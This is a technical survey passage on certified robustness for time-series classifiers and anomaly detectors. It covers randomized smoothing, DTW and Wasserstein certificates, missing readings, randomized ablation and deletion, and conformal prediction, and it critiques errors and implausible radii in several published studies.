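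The true percentiles are unknown, so the method estimates them by sorting the scores of 1,000 noisy copies. To be 99.9% sure of not underestimating the 84th percentile, it must use about the 877th smallest score. The certificate then requires at least 877 of the 1,000 copies to count as normal. For p = 0.5, this is equivalent to the usual vote between two classes and gives the same radius as Cohen and colleagues' formula. The largest l2 radius that 1,000 copies allow is again about 2.46σ.

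### From an l2 radius to a DTW radius

The conversion starts from the l2 radius r and looks for a DTW distance e that no series outside the l2 ball can undercut.

1. Compute the envelope of x for the chosen warping window and the slack at each time step.
2. Let R be the l2 size of all the slacks together, and M the largest slack at any one time step.
3. If r is at most R, set e to zero.
4. Otherwise, set e to the smallest Keogh lower bound of any series outside the l2 ball, for which the paper gives the formula e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

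If a series has a DTW distance from x below e, its Keogh lower bound is also below e. By the choice of e, the series then lies within the l2 ball, so the l2 certificate already covers it. The proof of the paper's Lemma 3.2 follows this reasoning. In step 3, a series can reach l2 distance R while staying inside the envelope. Its lower bound is then zero, so no positive e is possible.

For the pulse x, the slacks are 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so R is √14, or 3.74. The l2 radius must exceed 3.74 for the pulse to get any DTW certificate, but with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, it cannot exceed 1.23.

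The theorem defines DTW without a warping window, but the Keogh bound with window w applies only to alignments that stay within that window, so the certificate covers only those alignments. Read literally, the theorem also gives a guarantee for every series at DTW distance zero when e = 0. The delayed pulse x′ is at distance zero from x but may well have a different label, so e = 0 has to mean that there is no certificate.

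### The certificate covers no additional series

The lemma implies that every series in the certified DTW ball lies inside the l2 ball, so the DTW certificate protects no series that the l2 certificate left unprotected. It restates part of the l2 guarantee in a different distance. Liu and colleagues do not mention this consequence. They argue that l2 certificates leave detectors open to DTW attacks, but their conversion cannot close that gap.

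The conversion shows how much warping an l2 certificate happens to tolerate. It gives a positive answer only if r exceeds R, meaning that moving every reading to the edge of its envelope changes the window by less than the l2 radius. This happens mainly for nearly flat windows, where a delay changes very little.

Even simple shapes fail this test. For a flat series with one reading of height 3 and a warping window of 4, the width that Liu and colleagues use, the slack is 3 at the spike and at its eight neighbours, so R is 9. With 1,000 copies, certifying an l2 radius of 9 requires noise with σ of at least 3.66, which is larger than the spike. A z-normalised series of 50 readings that rises in a straight line has an R of 1.96, which is also too large to certify with σ = 0.5.

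The same conversion would work for classification, because the lemma applies to any l2 certificate. But it would certify little on the UCR archive. On CBF, Dong and colleagues' average radius of 0.979 at σ = 0.4 would give a positive DTW radius only if the root mean square of the slacks were below about 0.09 standard deviations. CBF readings are noisy and vary much more than this within a few time steps.

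Users concerned about a delay of the whole series can use a simpler method. They can shift the series by each whole number of steps from −4 to 4 and compute an l2 certificate for each of the nine copies. If all nine have the same label, the certificates together cover every such shift, combined with any perturbation within that copy's certified l2 radius. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.9%. This method does not cover uneven stretching, for which the number of possible alignments grows too fast to check one by one.

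### The printed radius is too large

The formula in step 4 overstates the radius. To find the series farthest from x for a given lower bound, Appendix B of the paper uses up the slack at every time step and then puts all the remaining change into the step with the most slack. Spreading the remaining change across the time steps in proportion to their slack gives a greater distance for the same lower bound. If the parts outside the envelope have l2 size d, the distance from x is at most R + d. A series at distance r therefore has a lower bound of at least r − R, and spreading the change in proportion achieves exactly that, so the correct formula is e = r − R.

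With two time steps, a slack of 1 at each and r = 2, the correct radius is 0.586, but the printed formula gives 0.732. The two formulas give the same radius only if all the slack is at one time step.

The error also breaks the guarantee, as an example with seven readings shows. Let x = (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4), w = 1 and r = 3.99. Five of the slacks are 1 and the other two are zero, so the printed formula gives a DTW radius of 2.45. The series (0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 4) is within that radius, at a DTW distance of 2 from x, but its l2 distance from x is 4. A linear detector can have its decision boundary between the two series, more than 3.99 from x, and so give them opposite labels despite the certificate. The correct radius is 1.75, which excludes the second series.

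The overstatement can be large when many time steps have similar slack. In a window of 50 readings with a slack of 0.05 at each, an l2 radius of 0.5 gives a DTW radius of 0.31 by the printed formula but only 0.15 by the correct one. The error doesn't change the share of inputs with a positive radius, because both formulas give a positive radius exactly when r exceeds R.

Appendix C of the paper extends the method to other norms with a different formula, which subtracts only the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the envelope. In the example with two time steps, this formula gives 1.73, almost three times the correct value.

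### Results on anomaly-detection data

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors (COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS) on eight datasets. SMAP and MSL contain NASA spacecraft data, and SMD records the load on computer servers. Three others come from the NIPS-TS benchmark collection. By default, they used windows of 50 time steps, a warping window of 4, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies.

The remaining two, UCR-1 and UCR-2, are single long recordings that do not come from the UCR classification archive. Each has 35,000 time steps for training and about 45,000 for testing, of which 1.38% are anomalous in UCR-1 and 0.67% in UCR-2. Liu and colleagues credit them to a paper by Wu and Keogh on anomaly-detection benchmarks. Results on UCR-1 are therefore not comparable with those on datasets such as CBF.

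Liu and colleagues measure detection with the F1-score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of anomalies found. They use a point-adjusted version, which by the usual convention counts a whole anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. The table shows six of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector, with the DTW radii as printed.

| Dataset | Detector | F1 before smoothing | F1 after smoothing | Mean DTW radius | Inputs certified |
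|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAP | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51.06% |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99.46% |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.013 | 10.56% |
| NIPS-TS-CREDITCARD | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.86% |
| UCR-1 | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.177 | 69.43% |
| UCR-2 | COUTA | 0.886 | 0.842 | 0.022 | 38.84% |

The radii are small. A SMAP window has 1,250 values (50 time steps in 25 channels), so a change with an l2 norm of 0.037, spread evenly, alters each value by 0.001.

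After smoothing, COUTA has the highest share of certified decisions in the whole experiment, 99.86% on the credit-card data, but it is useless as a detector there. Only 0.17% of the data is anomalous, so flagging every input would give an F1-score of about 0.003, and COUTA scores the same. The radius statistics include wrong decisions, so a detector that always gives the same answer can do well on them, as the averages on ChlorineConcentration also showed. Liu and colleagues also report certified F1-scores, which avoid this problem. On SMAP, COUTA with σ = 1.0 keeps a certified F1-score of about 0.5 against attempts to hide anomalies within a DTW distance of 0.2, although this figure depends on the printed formula.

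Longer inputs are harder to certify. On SMD, the share of inputs that COUTA certifies falls from 92.59% with inputs of 10 time steps to 77.99% with 50 and 41.05% with 200. For inputs of 50 time steps, widening the warping window from 2 to 10 also reduces the share, from 82.75% to 71.05%. Longer inputs and wider warping windows both tend to increase R, but the number of noisy copies and σ still cap r at 1.23.

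Some of the printed radii exceed this cap. By either formula, a DTW radius cannot be larger than the l2 radius it comes from, so none should exceed 1.23. Yet the largest radii for DeepSVDDTS are 2.35 on MSL, 2.32 on SMD and 2.24 on NIPS-TS-SWAN. A radius of 2.35 would require about five million noisy copies, all with the same decision. For COUTA at σ = 0.1, the cap is 0.246, but the largest radius on NIPS-TS-WATER is 0.473. The program must have differed from the published procedure, so the printed radii are unreliable even apart from the error in the formula.

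### F1-scores under attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with the DTW-AR method at a DTW distance of up to 1.0. The table gives F1-scores.

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | l2-certified, attacked | DTW-certified, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
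| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW-certified detector has the highest score under attack on all four datasets, and on UCR-1 it leads the l2-certified one by 0.187. The conversion to DTW cannot have caused this lead, because the detector makes its decision from the smoothed score alone and the DTW radius is computed separately. Liu and colleagues describe standard smoothing as an average of the scores, whereas their own method denoises the noisy copies first and then takes a percentile of the scores. Either difference could explain the lead. Testing the value of the percentile would require giving both defences the same denoiser.

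The certificates do not guarantee these scores either. COUTA's largest certified radius on UCR-1 is 0.413, well below the attack's limit of 1.0. The results show only how the detectors performed against one attack. Scores also vary considerably between runs. On MSL, the DTW-certified detector scores 0.784 under attack but only 0.706 without an attack in the main results.

### Wasserstein smoothing

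Wasserstein distance is the work needed to turn one series into another, where each value is an amount of material at that time step. Moving one unit by one time step counts as 1 unit of work. For two series with the same total, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between their running totals. The running totals of the pulse x are 0, 1, 4, 5, 5, 5, and those of the delayed pulse x′ are 0, 0, 1, 4, 5, 5. They differ by 1, 3 and 1, so the distance is 5. If both pulses are first scaled to a total of 1, the distance is 1.

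*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* applies a smoothing method that Levine and Feizi developed for images. It adds random noise to the flow of material between time steps instead of to the readings. The total size of the flow equals the Wasserstein distance, so an existing certificate for the sum of absolute changes carries over. The noise follows a Laplace distribution with parameter σ, and a radius ζ is certified if the winning class's average score f satisfies

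f ≥ e^(2√2·ζ/σ) · (1 − f).

The theorem assumes that each input is a probability distribution, but the experiments use electrocardiogram datasets from the UCR classification archive, whose z-normalised series contain negative values and sum to zero. In one dimension, the argument still works for these series because it uses only running totals. However, it covers only changes that leave the sum of the series unchanged, and the paper's attack does not enforce this restriction.

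The main results are for ECG200, ECG5000 and ECGFiveDays, which have 100, 4,500 and 861 test series respectively. With σ = 0.01 and 100 noisy copies, certified accuracy can reach 100% at radii below 0.01, then falls until the radius is about 0.1. At that radius, the condition requires a winning score within a trillionth of 1, which 100 copies cannot establish. The published condition does not allow for sampling error. With an error probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies would support a radius of only about 0.009. Delaying the scaled pulse by one step is a change more than 100 times as large as that radius.

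Smoothing with σ = 0.1 recovered the correct label for some series that the attack had changed, but helped little once the Wasserstein distance exceeded 0.06. The paper concludes that the method has limited success on time series and leaves room for stronger certificates.

### Hamming distance after a coarse encoding

Another way to tolerate small differences in timing is to discard detail before classification. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* does this with GunPoint, the UCR dataset of hand movements. It takes the first half of each series, cuts it into windows of 15 readings and describes each window by a two-letter word from a two-letter alphabet, which gives a ten-bit code. The paper states its certificate in Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two codes differ.

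Smoothing randomly flips bits, making codes farther from the original less likely. The class is certified if its vote share would stay above one half even after the largest drop that the permitted number of flips could cause. The study focuses on a quantum algorithm that needs roughly the square root of the usual number of noisy copies. On a simulated quantum computer, the algorithm certified more GunPoint series with 20, 50 and 120 calls to the classifier than ordinary smoothing did with 50, 100 and 500. The classifier's accuracy was 92%, and each series took about 21 minutes to simulate on a server with 128 processor cores.

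This kind of certificate can cover changes that an l2 ball excludes. A peak may move within its part of the window, or grow much taller, without changing any bits. But if a stretch of readings lies close to the boundary between two letters, a tiny change flips a bit. A certified number of flips therefore does not correspond to a fixed error size in the readings.

Sampling is also unnecessary with ten bits, because there are only 1,024 possible codes. Running an ordinary classifier once on each code would give the exact certificate for every series. For one series, 11 runs are enough to check that no single bit flip changes the label.

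## Missing values and series of unequal length

DTW and the other distances in the previous section compare complete recordings. But a loose electrode or a dropped radio packet leaves missing values, and recordings of the same event differ in length. An l2 certificate applies only after each empty position is filled with a number, and the size of the perturbation depends on the numbers used.

### One lost reading, three perturbations

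The series x = (−1, 1, 3, 0, −1, −2) has mean zero. If the recorder loses one reading, the usual repairs are to enter zero, repeat the previous reading or interpolate between the two neighbours. The table gives the l2 distance between x and each repaired series.

| Lost reading | True value | Zero | Last value | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
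| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each of the three repairs is the best one for one of the lost readings. A certificate of radius 1.5 at x would cover four of the nine cases, but identifying those four requires knowing the lost value.

Longer gaps soon exceed any radius in the published results. The readings of a z-normalised series have a mean square of one, so replacing g typical readings with zeros changes the series by about √g. Losing 13 of the 128 readings in a CBF series, about a tenth, changes it by about 3.6. Dong and colleagues' average radius on CBF at σ = 0.4 is 0.979, slightly less than the change from losing one typical reading. With 1,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 3.6 would require σ to be at least 1.5, even if the classifier gave every copy the same label.

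When the positions of the missing readings are known, a better guarantee is that the label stays the same whatever those readings were. Bound propagation can provide this if the sensor's range is limited. It sets the interval at each missing position to the sensor's full range, keeps the other readings fixed and checks whether the predicted class still has the highest score.

Database researchers have studied the same kind of guarantee for gaps in the training data, rather than in the series to be classified. Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, call a prediction certain if every way of completing the training set leads to the same label. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, they can check this in linear or polynomial time, although the number of completions is exponential. Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers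 over Missing Data*, give a polynomial-time test for naive Bayes. They also study an attacker who deletes training values to make predictions uncertain. Finding the best deletions is easy for a single test point but NP-complete for several at once.

### The filling step belongs inside the certified system

If the certificate is computed after the gaps are filled, its radius applies to the filled series, not to the sensor's readings. Suppose a gap of eight readings is filled with the last reading before it, and that reading is off by 0.1. Nine values in the filled series are then off by 0.1, an l2 change of 0.3. A radius r on the filled series therefore covers an error of only r/3 in the original reading. With linear interpolation, the error shrinks across the gap, and the total l2 change is 0.19.

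Filling a missing value with zero affects only that reading, but normalising the series afterwards spreads the error to the others. If zero replaces the third reading of x, the mean drops from 0 to −0.5, and normalising again also changes the five intact readings.

*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019), a paper on logistic regression with missing features, makes a related criticism of imputation, which means filling gaps with estimates. Imputation methods are designed to approximate the true values, but they do not model how the estimates interact with the trained classifier.

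Randomized smoothing can certify the filling step, the normalisation and the network together, because they form one function of the observed readings. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to any such function, so Gaussian noise can be added to the observed readings before the gaps are filled. The certified radius then applies to errors in those readings, even if a neural network does the filling. The drawback is that the filling step has to run again for every noisy copy.

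### Masks and time stamps as inputs

The certificate just described holds for one fixed pattern of gaps. Many networks for incomplete data also receive that pattern as an input, encoded as a mask with 1 for an observed reading and 0 for a missing one. A hospital classifier, for example, might predict "high risk" whenever a certain blood test is present, whatever its result. Noise added to the results never changes its prediction, so every patient gets the largest radius that the number of noisy copies allows, even though removing the test from the record changes the label.

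A mask needs its own certificate if an attacker or a faulty device can alter it. For a series of 166 readings, a program could check all 166 ways of hiding one reading, but there are 748,660 ways of hiding three, and each would need its own smoothed vote.

A certificate that treats time stamps as fixed also does not cover timing errors, such as a clock that runs fast or a record with the wrong time. Smoothing could add noise to the times as well as the values, but an l2 ball over both would combine different units, such as seconds and millivolts, and the noise could put readings in the wrong order.

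### What happens when a tenth of the readings are set to zero

Dong and colleagues' self-ensemble uses masks that set about 10% of the readings to zero, so its results give some evidence of how smoothed networks perform when values are missing. The table compares networks with and without binomial masks on CricketX at σ = 0.1.

| Network | ACR without masks | ACR with masks | Accuracy without masks | Accuracy with masks |
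|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.230 | 0.240 | 82.3% | 83.6% |
| MACNN | 0.219 | 0.233 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.237 | 0.230 | 72.8% | 68.5% |

Dong and colleagues attribute LSTM-FCN's poor result to its recurrent part, in which one missing value can distort everything that follows. A convolutional filter covers several neighbouring readings at once, so it can make up for a gap. They therefore recommend masks only for convolutional and attention-based networks.

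Their full results support this more for the radii than for accuracy. Across the 30 combinations of dataset and noise level, binomial masks raise the average radius in 23 cases for InceptionTime, 16 for MACNN and 14 for LSTM-FCN. But they lower accuracy in 26 cases for MACNN, which uses attention, and in 25 for LSTM-FCN. On the three Cricket datasets, the average accuracy loss is 3.9 percentage points for MACNN, 3.3 for LSTM-FCN and only 0.8 for InceptionTime.

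The results on SyntheticControl contradict the explanation. At σ = 0.8, masks reduce InceptionTime's accuracy from 100% to 83.0%, but LSTM-FCN's only from 99.3% to 90.3%.

The certificates behind these figures cover only l2 changes to a complete series, so they do not guarantee robustness to missing data. The program selects the masks and applies them to that series as part of the defence. The networks were also trained on masked data, so the results do not show how an ordinary network would perform when a sensor fails.

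### Randomized ablation

Randomly hiding values, instead of adding noise, can provide a certificate for lost or corrupted readings. Levine and Feizi developed this method for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019). Their classifier keeps k randomly chosen pixels, replaces the rest with a null symbol and takes a vote over many such copies.

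The null symbol has to differ from every genuine value, but Dong and colleagues mask with zero, which is also an ordinary reading. Levine and Feizi encode a grey level s between 0 and 1 as the pair (s, 1 − s) and null as (0, 0). Encoding a z-normalised reading v as (v, 1) would also keep it distinct from null.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose m of a series' T readings change, by any amount. If none of them is among the k that a copy keeps, the copy looks exactly as it did before. There are C(T, k) ways to choose k readings from T, and C(T − m, k) of them avoid all m changed readings. The chance that a random copy misses the change is therefore

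q = C(T − m, k) / C(T, k) = (T−k)/T · (T−k−1)/(T−1) · … · (T−k−m+1)/(T−m+1).

Only the other copies, a share of 1 − q, can change their votes. The winning label is certified if p − (1 − q) is above one half, where p is the lower confidence limit on that label's vote share. The table gives q for T = 166, the length of a ChlorineConcentration series.

| Readings kept (k) | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
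|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.0% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 52.8% |
| 20 | 88.0% | 67.9% | 52.2% | 26.6% |
| 40 | 75.9% | 43.5% | 24.7% | 5.8% |
| 80 | 51.8% | 13.7% | 3.5% | 0.1% |

Since the winning class's share of the votes, p, cannot exceed 1, a certificate is possible only if q, the chance that a sample contains no changed readings, is above 50%. A classifier that sees 20 of the 166 readings at a time can therefore be certified against at most five changed readings, and only if at least 97.8% of the votes agree. To be certified against the loss of 10% of the readings, or 17, it could see at most six at a time.

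So few readings are enough when a class shows up as a slow trend, but not when it depends on a wave three readings wide. With k = 20, 68% of the copies contain no part of such a wave. A certificate for m = 3 would be wrong for this class anyway, because changing those three readings can change the true label.

The certificate can also be computed from an incomplete recording once the gap is filled. The filled series differs from the complete one only in the gap, so if it is certified against changes to at least as many readings as were lost, the complete series would have received the same label. This holds even if neither the lost values nor their range is known.

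Levine and Feizi tested ablation only on images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, keeping 45 pixels gave an accuracy of about 97% and certified more than half of the images against any change to eight pixels. The median certificate on ImageNet was 16 pixels. Their bounds are often loose, according to *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), which credits Jia and colleagues with a later improvement. There is no known test of ablation on time series. In a multivariate series, a time step could count as one reading even if all its channels fail, just as Levine and Feizi count a colour pixel once.

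### Long gaps

Ablation's guarantee is no stronger when the lost readings are known to be next to each other. Levine and Feizi's follow-up paper, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), shows the effect of this limitation on images. Ablation certified 13.28% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to a 5-by-5-pixel patch when it kept 25 pixels, and none when it kept 50 or more.

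Each copy of a time series could keep one unbroken window of readings instead of scattered ones. A series of 166 readings contains 147 windows of length 20, and a gap of 17 readings touches at most 36 of them. If at least 110 windows vote for the same class, the gap leaves at least 74 of those votes unchanged, which is a majority. The program can classify all 147 windows, so the certificate needs no sampling and has no error probability. This method gives the classifier 20 readings at a time instead of six, but it covers only one gap, and the class has to be recognisable from most of the windows.

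### Random deletion and edit distance

Some recorders don't mark a lost reading, so the later readings each move up one place. If x loses its second reading and a program adds a zero at the end, the l2 distance from the original is 4.36, larger than for any repair in the first table. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures such changes by edit distance, the fewest deletions, insertions and replacements that turn one sequence into another, so losing one reading counts as 1 wherever it occurs.

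Randomized deletion removes each element of a series independently with probability d, closes the gaps and takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for many such shortened copies. Its certificates cover insertions and replacements as well as deletions. If p is the winning class's vote share on the original series, its share after m edits of any kind is at least p − 1 + dᵐ. With d = 0.9 and a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies, this bound stays above one half for up to six edits.

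The guarantee is much larger if an adversary can only remove readings, because they cannot introduce misleading ones. With probability dᵐ, the random deletions include all m lost readings, and then the complete and incomplete series produce the same copies. The winner's share on the incomplete series is therefore at least 1 − (1 − p)/dᵐ. With the same d and the same unanimous vote, the label is certified against the loss of any 40 readings.

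This larger figure requires a certificate computed on the complete series and is useful for testing a classifier before deployment. A deployed system that receives an incomplete series has to work from that series to the complete one, which would give the same class a share of at least dᵐ·p. This bound again allows only six lost readings.

The same bounds hold if null symbols replace the lost and hidden readings, so that the remaining readings keep their positions. This would suit time series better than deletion. At d = 0.9, deletion shortens an interval of 40 readings to about four, give or take two, which makes it hard to separate two classes that differ only in that interval.

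Huang and colleagues tested the method only on malware, treating each program file as a sequence of bytes. With a deletion rate of d = 99.5%, accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for an undefended network, and the median certificate covered 137 edits, or 0.06% of a typical file. At the same rate, a series of 166 readings would keep less than one reading on average. The method requires a finite alphabet, so sensor readings would have to be rounded to a fixed set of values. Even then, slight noise that alters every reading could count as 166 replacements, so an edit certificate cannot replace an l2 certificate.

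### Irregularly sampled clinical records

Clinical records often have gaps because staff take measurements when they are needed, not at fixed times. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) certifies forecasts on PhysioNet, a set of 8,000 records of up to 48 hours with 35 irregularly sampled variables. The network takes the measurements and their times as input and uses a differential equation to model how a hidden state changes, so it can make a forecast for any moment.

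The solver for such an equation normally adapts its step sizes to the input. A range of inputs therefore leads to infinitely many sequences of steps, which bound propagation cannot handle. Zeqiri and colleagues restricted the solver to a discrete set of step sizes and merged sequences that reach the same time with the same step size. This left few enough cases to compute bounds for all of them.

In one experiment, the network predicted the last measurement without the data from the preceding 24 hours. A forecast counted as robust if its worst-case error was less than 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01. When inputs could change by up to 0.1 (measured in standard deviations for most inputs), no forecast from an ordinarily trained network could be certified as robust. Certified training raised the share of certified forecasts to 68.0% or 89.4%, depending on its strength, while the mean error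 rose only from 0.512 to 0.515 or 0.537.

These certificates cover small changes in the inputs, not the loss of a measurement. The study's classification experiments use only images.

### Series of unequal length

Most classifiers used on the archives need inputs of the same length, so series of unequal length must first be padded, cut or resampled, and each method changes what a certified radius means.

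- Padding adds values that no sensor recorded. The shortest Character Trajectories series has 60 time steps in three channels, or 180 values, and padding to 182 steps makes it 546. At radius 0.5, an even change over the real readings can be 0.037 per value, but dividing by √546 gives only 0.021. An extra reading at the end lies within the radius if it is close enough to the padding value, whereas an extra reading at the start shifts the whole series.
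- Cutting all series to the shortest length removes everything after that point. The certificate then covers any change to the removed part, but only because the classifier never sees it.
- Resampling stretches a series of 60 readings to 180 by interpolation. A constant offset then affects three times as many values, so its l2 size grows by √3. A radius of 0.5 on the stretched series covers an offset with an l2 size of only 0.29 on the original. Resampling also hides the duration, so slow and fast versions of the same movement become almost identical.

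Gaussian smoothing can use a different σ for each length without a new proof, because an l2 ball contains only series of the same length. Deletion smoothing needs a new proof if its deletion rate varies with length, because a single deletion changes the length and therefore the rate. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) supply that proof in *AdaptDel*. Their method deletes a larger share of longer sequences, so that those of average length or more all keep about the same number of elements. Below the average length it uses a fixed minimum rate, so shorter sequences keep fewer. On four text datasets, it increased the mean certified radius over earlier methods by an average of more than 50% and reduced accuracy by at most two percentage points. They name time-series analysis as a field with the same problem but did not test the method on time series.

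Formal verification can also accept inputs of any length if the network does. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, use networks whose layers apply the same weights at every time step. They describe the possible inputs as a star set, which is a central series plus combinations of basis vectors whose coefficients satisfy linear constraints. Each layer turns this set into another that contains every possible output of that layer.

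Both networks perform regression. One estimates a battery's charge from five features, and the other estimates a jet engine's remaining life from 17. All the reported tests use inputs of 30 time steps and perturb the values but not the length. The results therefore show that the tool can handle different lengths in principle, but they don't show that a prediction is stable when the length changes.

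On the battery data, the output stayed within 5% of the true charge at all 100 time steps tested when one feature had noise of up to 10% of the mean. With noise in all five features, the proof succeeded at every step for 1% noise and at none for 2.5%. On the engine data, at most 13 of 100 outputs stayed within 10 of the true remaining life. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that this network follows the true value poorly, so noise is not the main reason for the low figure. The paper's text gives the noise levels for the engine data as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but its results table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%. Pal and colleagues left out noise in all features at all time steps on the engine data because it took too long to verify.

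No certified result appears to have been published on an archive dataset with its original missing values or unequal lengths. Character Trajectories comes closest because its archived series vary in length, but Belkhouja and Doppa used inputs of a single length.

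## Distribution shift: an automotive classifier with smoothing and conformal prediction

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training and test data, for example because they come from a person, device or season that the training data do not include. *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification* (Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for an automotive classifier. It combines randomized smoothing with conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels and guarantees how often that set contains the right one. The researchers came from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich.

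### One input or a whole population

A certificate for one heartbeat guarantees that the classifier gives nearby series the same label. It doesn't show how many beats from a new patient the classifier will label correctly. Certified accuracy describes only the population from which the test series came. For a new group of patients, a program can still compute a valid certificate for every beat, but without the true labels, nobody knows which certified labels are correct.

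The CySER slides list loss of calibration, changes of orientation, mismatched sampling and delays as changes that sensors undergo in ordinary use. Each is a perturbation whose size is the difference between what a well-placed sensor and a displaced one would record for the same movement. That difference is usually far larger than any certified l2 radius. For example, if an accelerometer measuring gravity (1 g) tilts by 10 degrees, each reading changes by about 0.17 g, which gives an l2 distance of 2.46 g over 200 time steps. With 1,000 noisy copies, certifying that radius requires noise with σ of at least 1 g, which is as large as the gravity signal.

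A new person is a harder case because her walk is not a perturbed version of anyone else's, so there is no original to measure a perturbation from. The l2 distance between two unrelated z-normalised series of 200 readings is about 20 (√400), which is more than five times the highest average radius in Dong and colleagues' table.

### Adding noise to the angle

Smoothing can cover a tilt much more efficiently if noise is added to the angle instead of the readings. Franco and colleagues similarly generalise smoothing to arbitrary transformations, and *TSS* (2020) had earlier developed separate smoothing procedures for different kinds of transformation.

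The simplest case works like adding one random offset to a whole channel. The method rotates each copy of the series about a known axis by a random angle, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and takes a vote. Tilting the sensor about that axis only shifts the mean of this noise, so Cohen and colleagues' formula certifies the label for every tilt smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where p is again the lower bound on the winner's vote share. With σ = 10 degrees and a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies, the limit is 24.6 degrees. An l2 certificate would need a radius of 6.0 g to cover the same tilt.

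This works because two rotations about the same axis combine into a single rotation by the sum of their angles. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) call this property additive composability in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* and require it for all the transformations they certify. The table applies the property to common changes in sensor data. The l2 sizes are for 200 readings with a root mean square of 1 and, for the tilt, a constant 1 g perpendicular to the axis.

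| Change | Series after the change | Do two changes add up? | Example of l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | x + θ | Yes | 1.41 for θ = 0.1 |
| Gain | 2^θ · x | Yes | 1.41 for a 10% increase |
| Linear drift | x + θt, where t runs from 0 to 1 | Yes | 0.82 for θ = 0.1 |
| Tilt about a known axis | x rotated by θ | Yes | 2.46 for 10 degrees |
| Delay, with the end cut off | x moved by θ steps | No, readings drop out | Depends on the shape |
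| Changed sampling rate | x stretched by interpolation | No, detail is lost | Depends on the shape |

Z-normalising each series removes the first two changes. Without it, they are harder to handle together because their order matters. For example, doubling a reading and then adding 1 gives a different result from adding 1 and then doubling. For the last two rows, a proof must also bound the error from lost or interpolated readings.

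A certificate for tilt covers only tilted copies of the series, so it does not apply if the sensor turns and also picks up interference. Here, one certificate can cover both. If the smoothing uses a random angle with standard deviation σ₁ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every reading, the label holds for a tilt φ together with an l2 error δ as long as (φ/σ₁)² + (‖δ‖/σ₂)² is less than Φ⁻¹(p)². With σ₁ = 10 degrees, σ₂ = 0.1 g and the same unanimous vote, the label holds for a tilt of 15 degrees together with an l2 error of up to about 0.19 g.

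In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, also from 2024, Franco, Spiegelberg and Lorenz argue that the noise should correspond to changes that could occur in the input. Other noise may still give a valid certificate, but the radius can become far too conservative.

### Conformal prediction with nine calibration series

Within limits, conformal prediction shows how often a classifier is right, which a radius does not, even one in degrees. It works with any classifier that outputs class probabilities, and it needs a calibration set of labelled series not used in training.

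1. For each calibration series, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. A high score marks a poor prediction.
2. Choose the share α of cases in which the final set may miss the true label. With n calibration series, sort the scores and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new series, compute the score that each class would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

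Suppose nine calibration series of human activity have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.90, and the user accepts a miss in 20% of cases. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.62, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. A class therefore needs a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 to enter the prediction set. If a new series has probabilities of 0.50 for walking, 0.41 for climbing stairs and 0.09 for standing, the set contains walking and climbing stairs. If the probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the set contains only walking.

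The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the ten series (nine for calibration and one new) were equally likely to come in any order. The true label's score for the new series is then equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, apart from ties. The set contains the true label whenever that rank is eight or lower, which happens 80% of the time. This holds however inaccurate the network is, but a poor network produces larger sets. Coverage is as easy to inflate as the average certified radius, because a set of all the classes always contains the right one, so a study also has to report the size of the sets.

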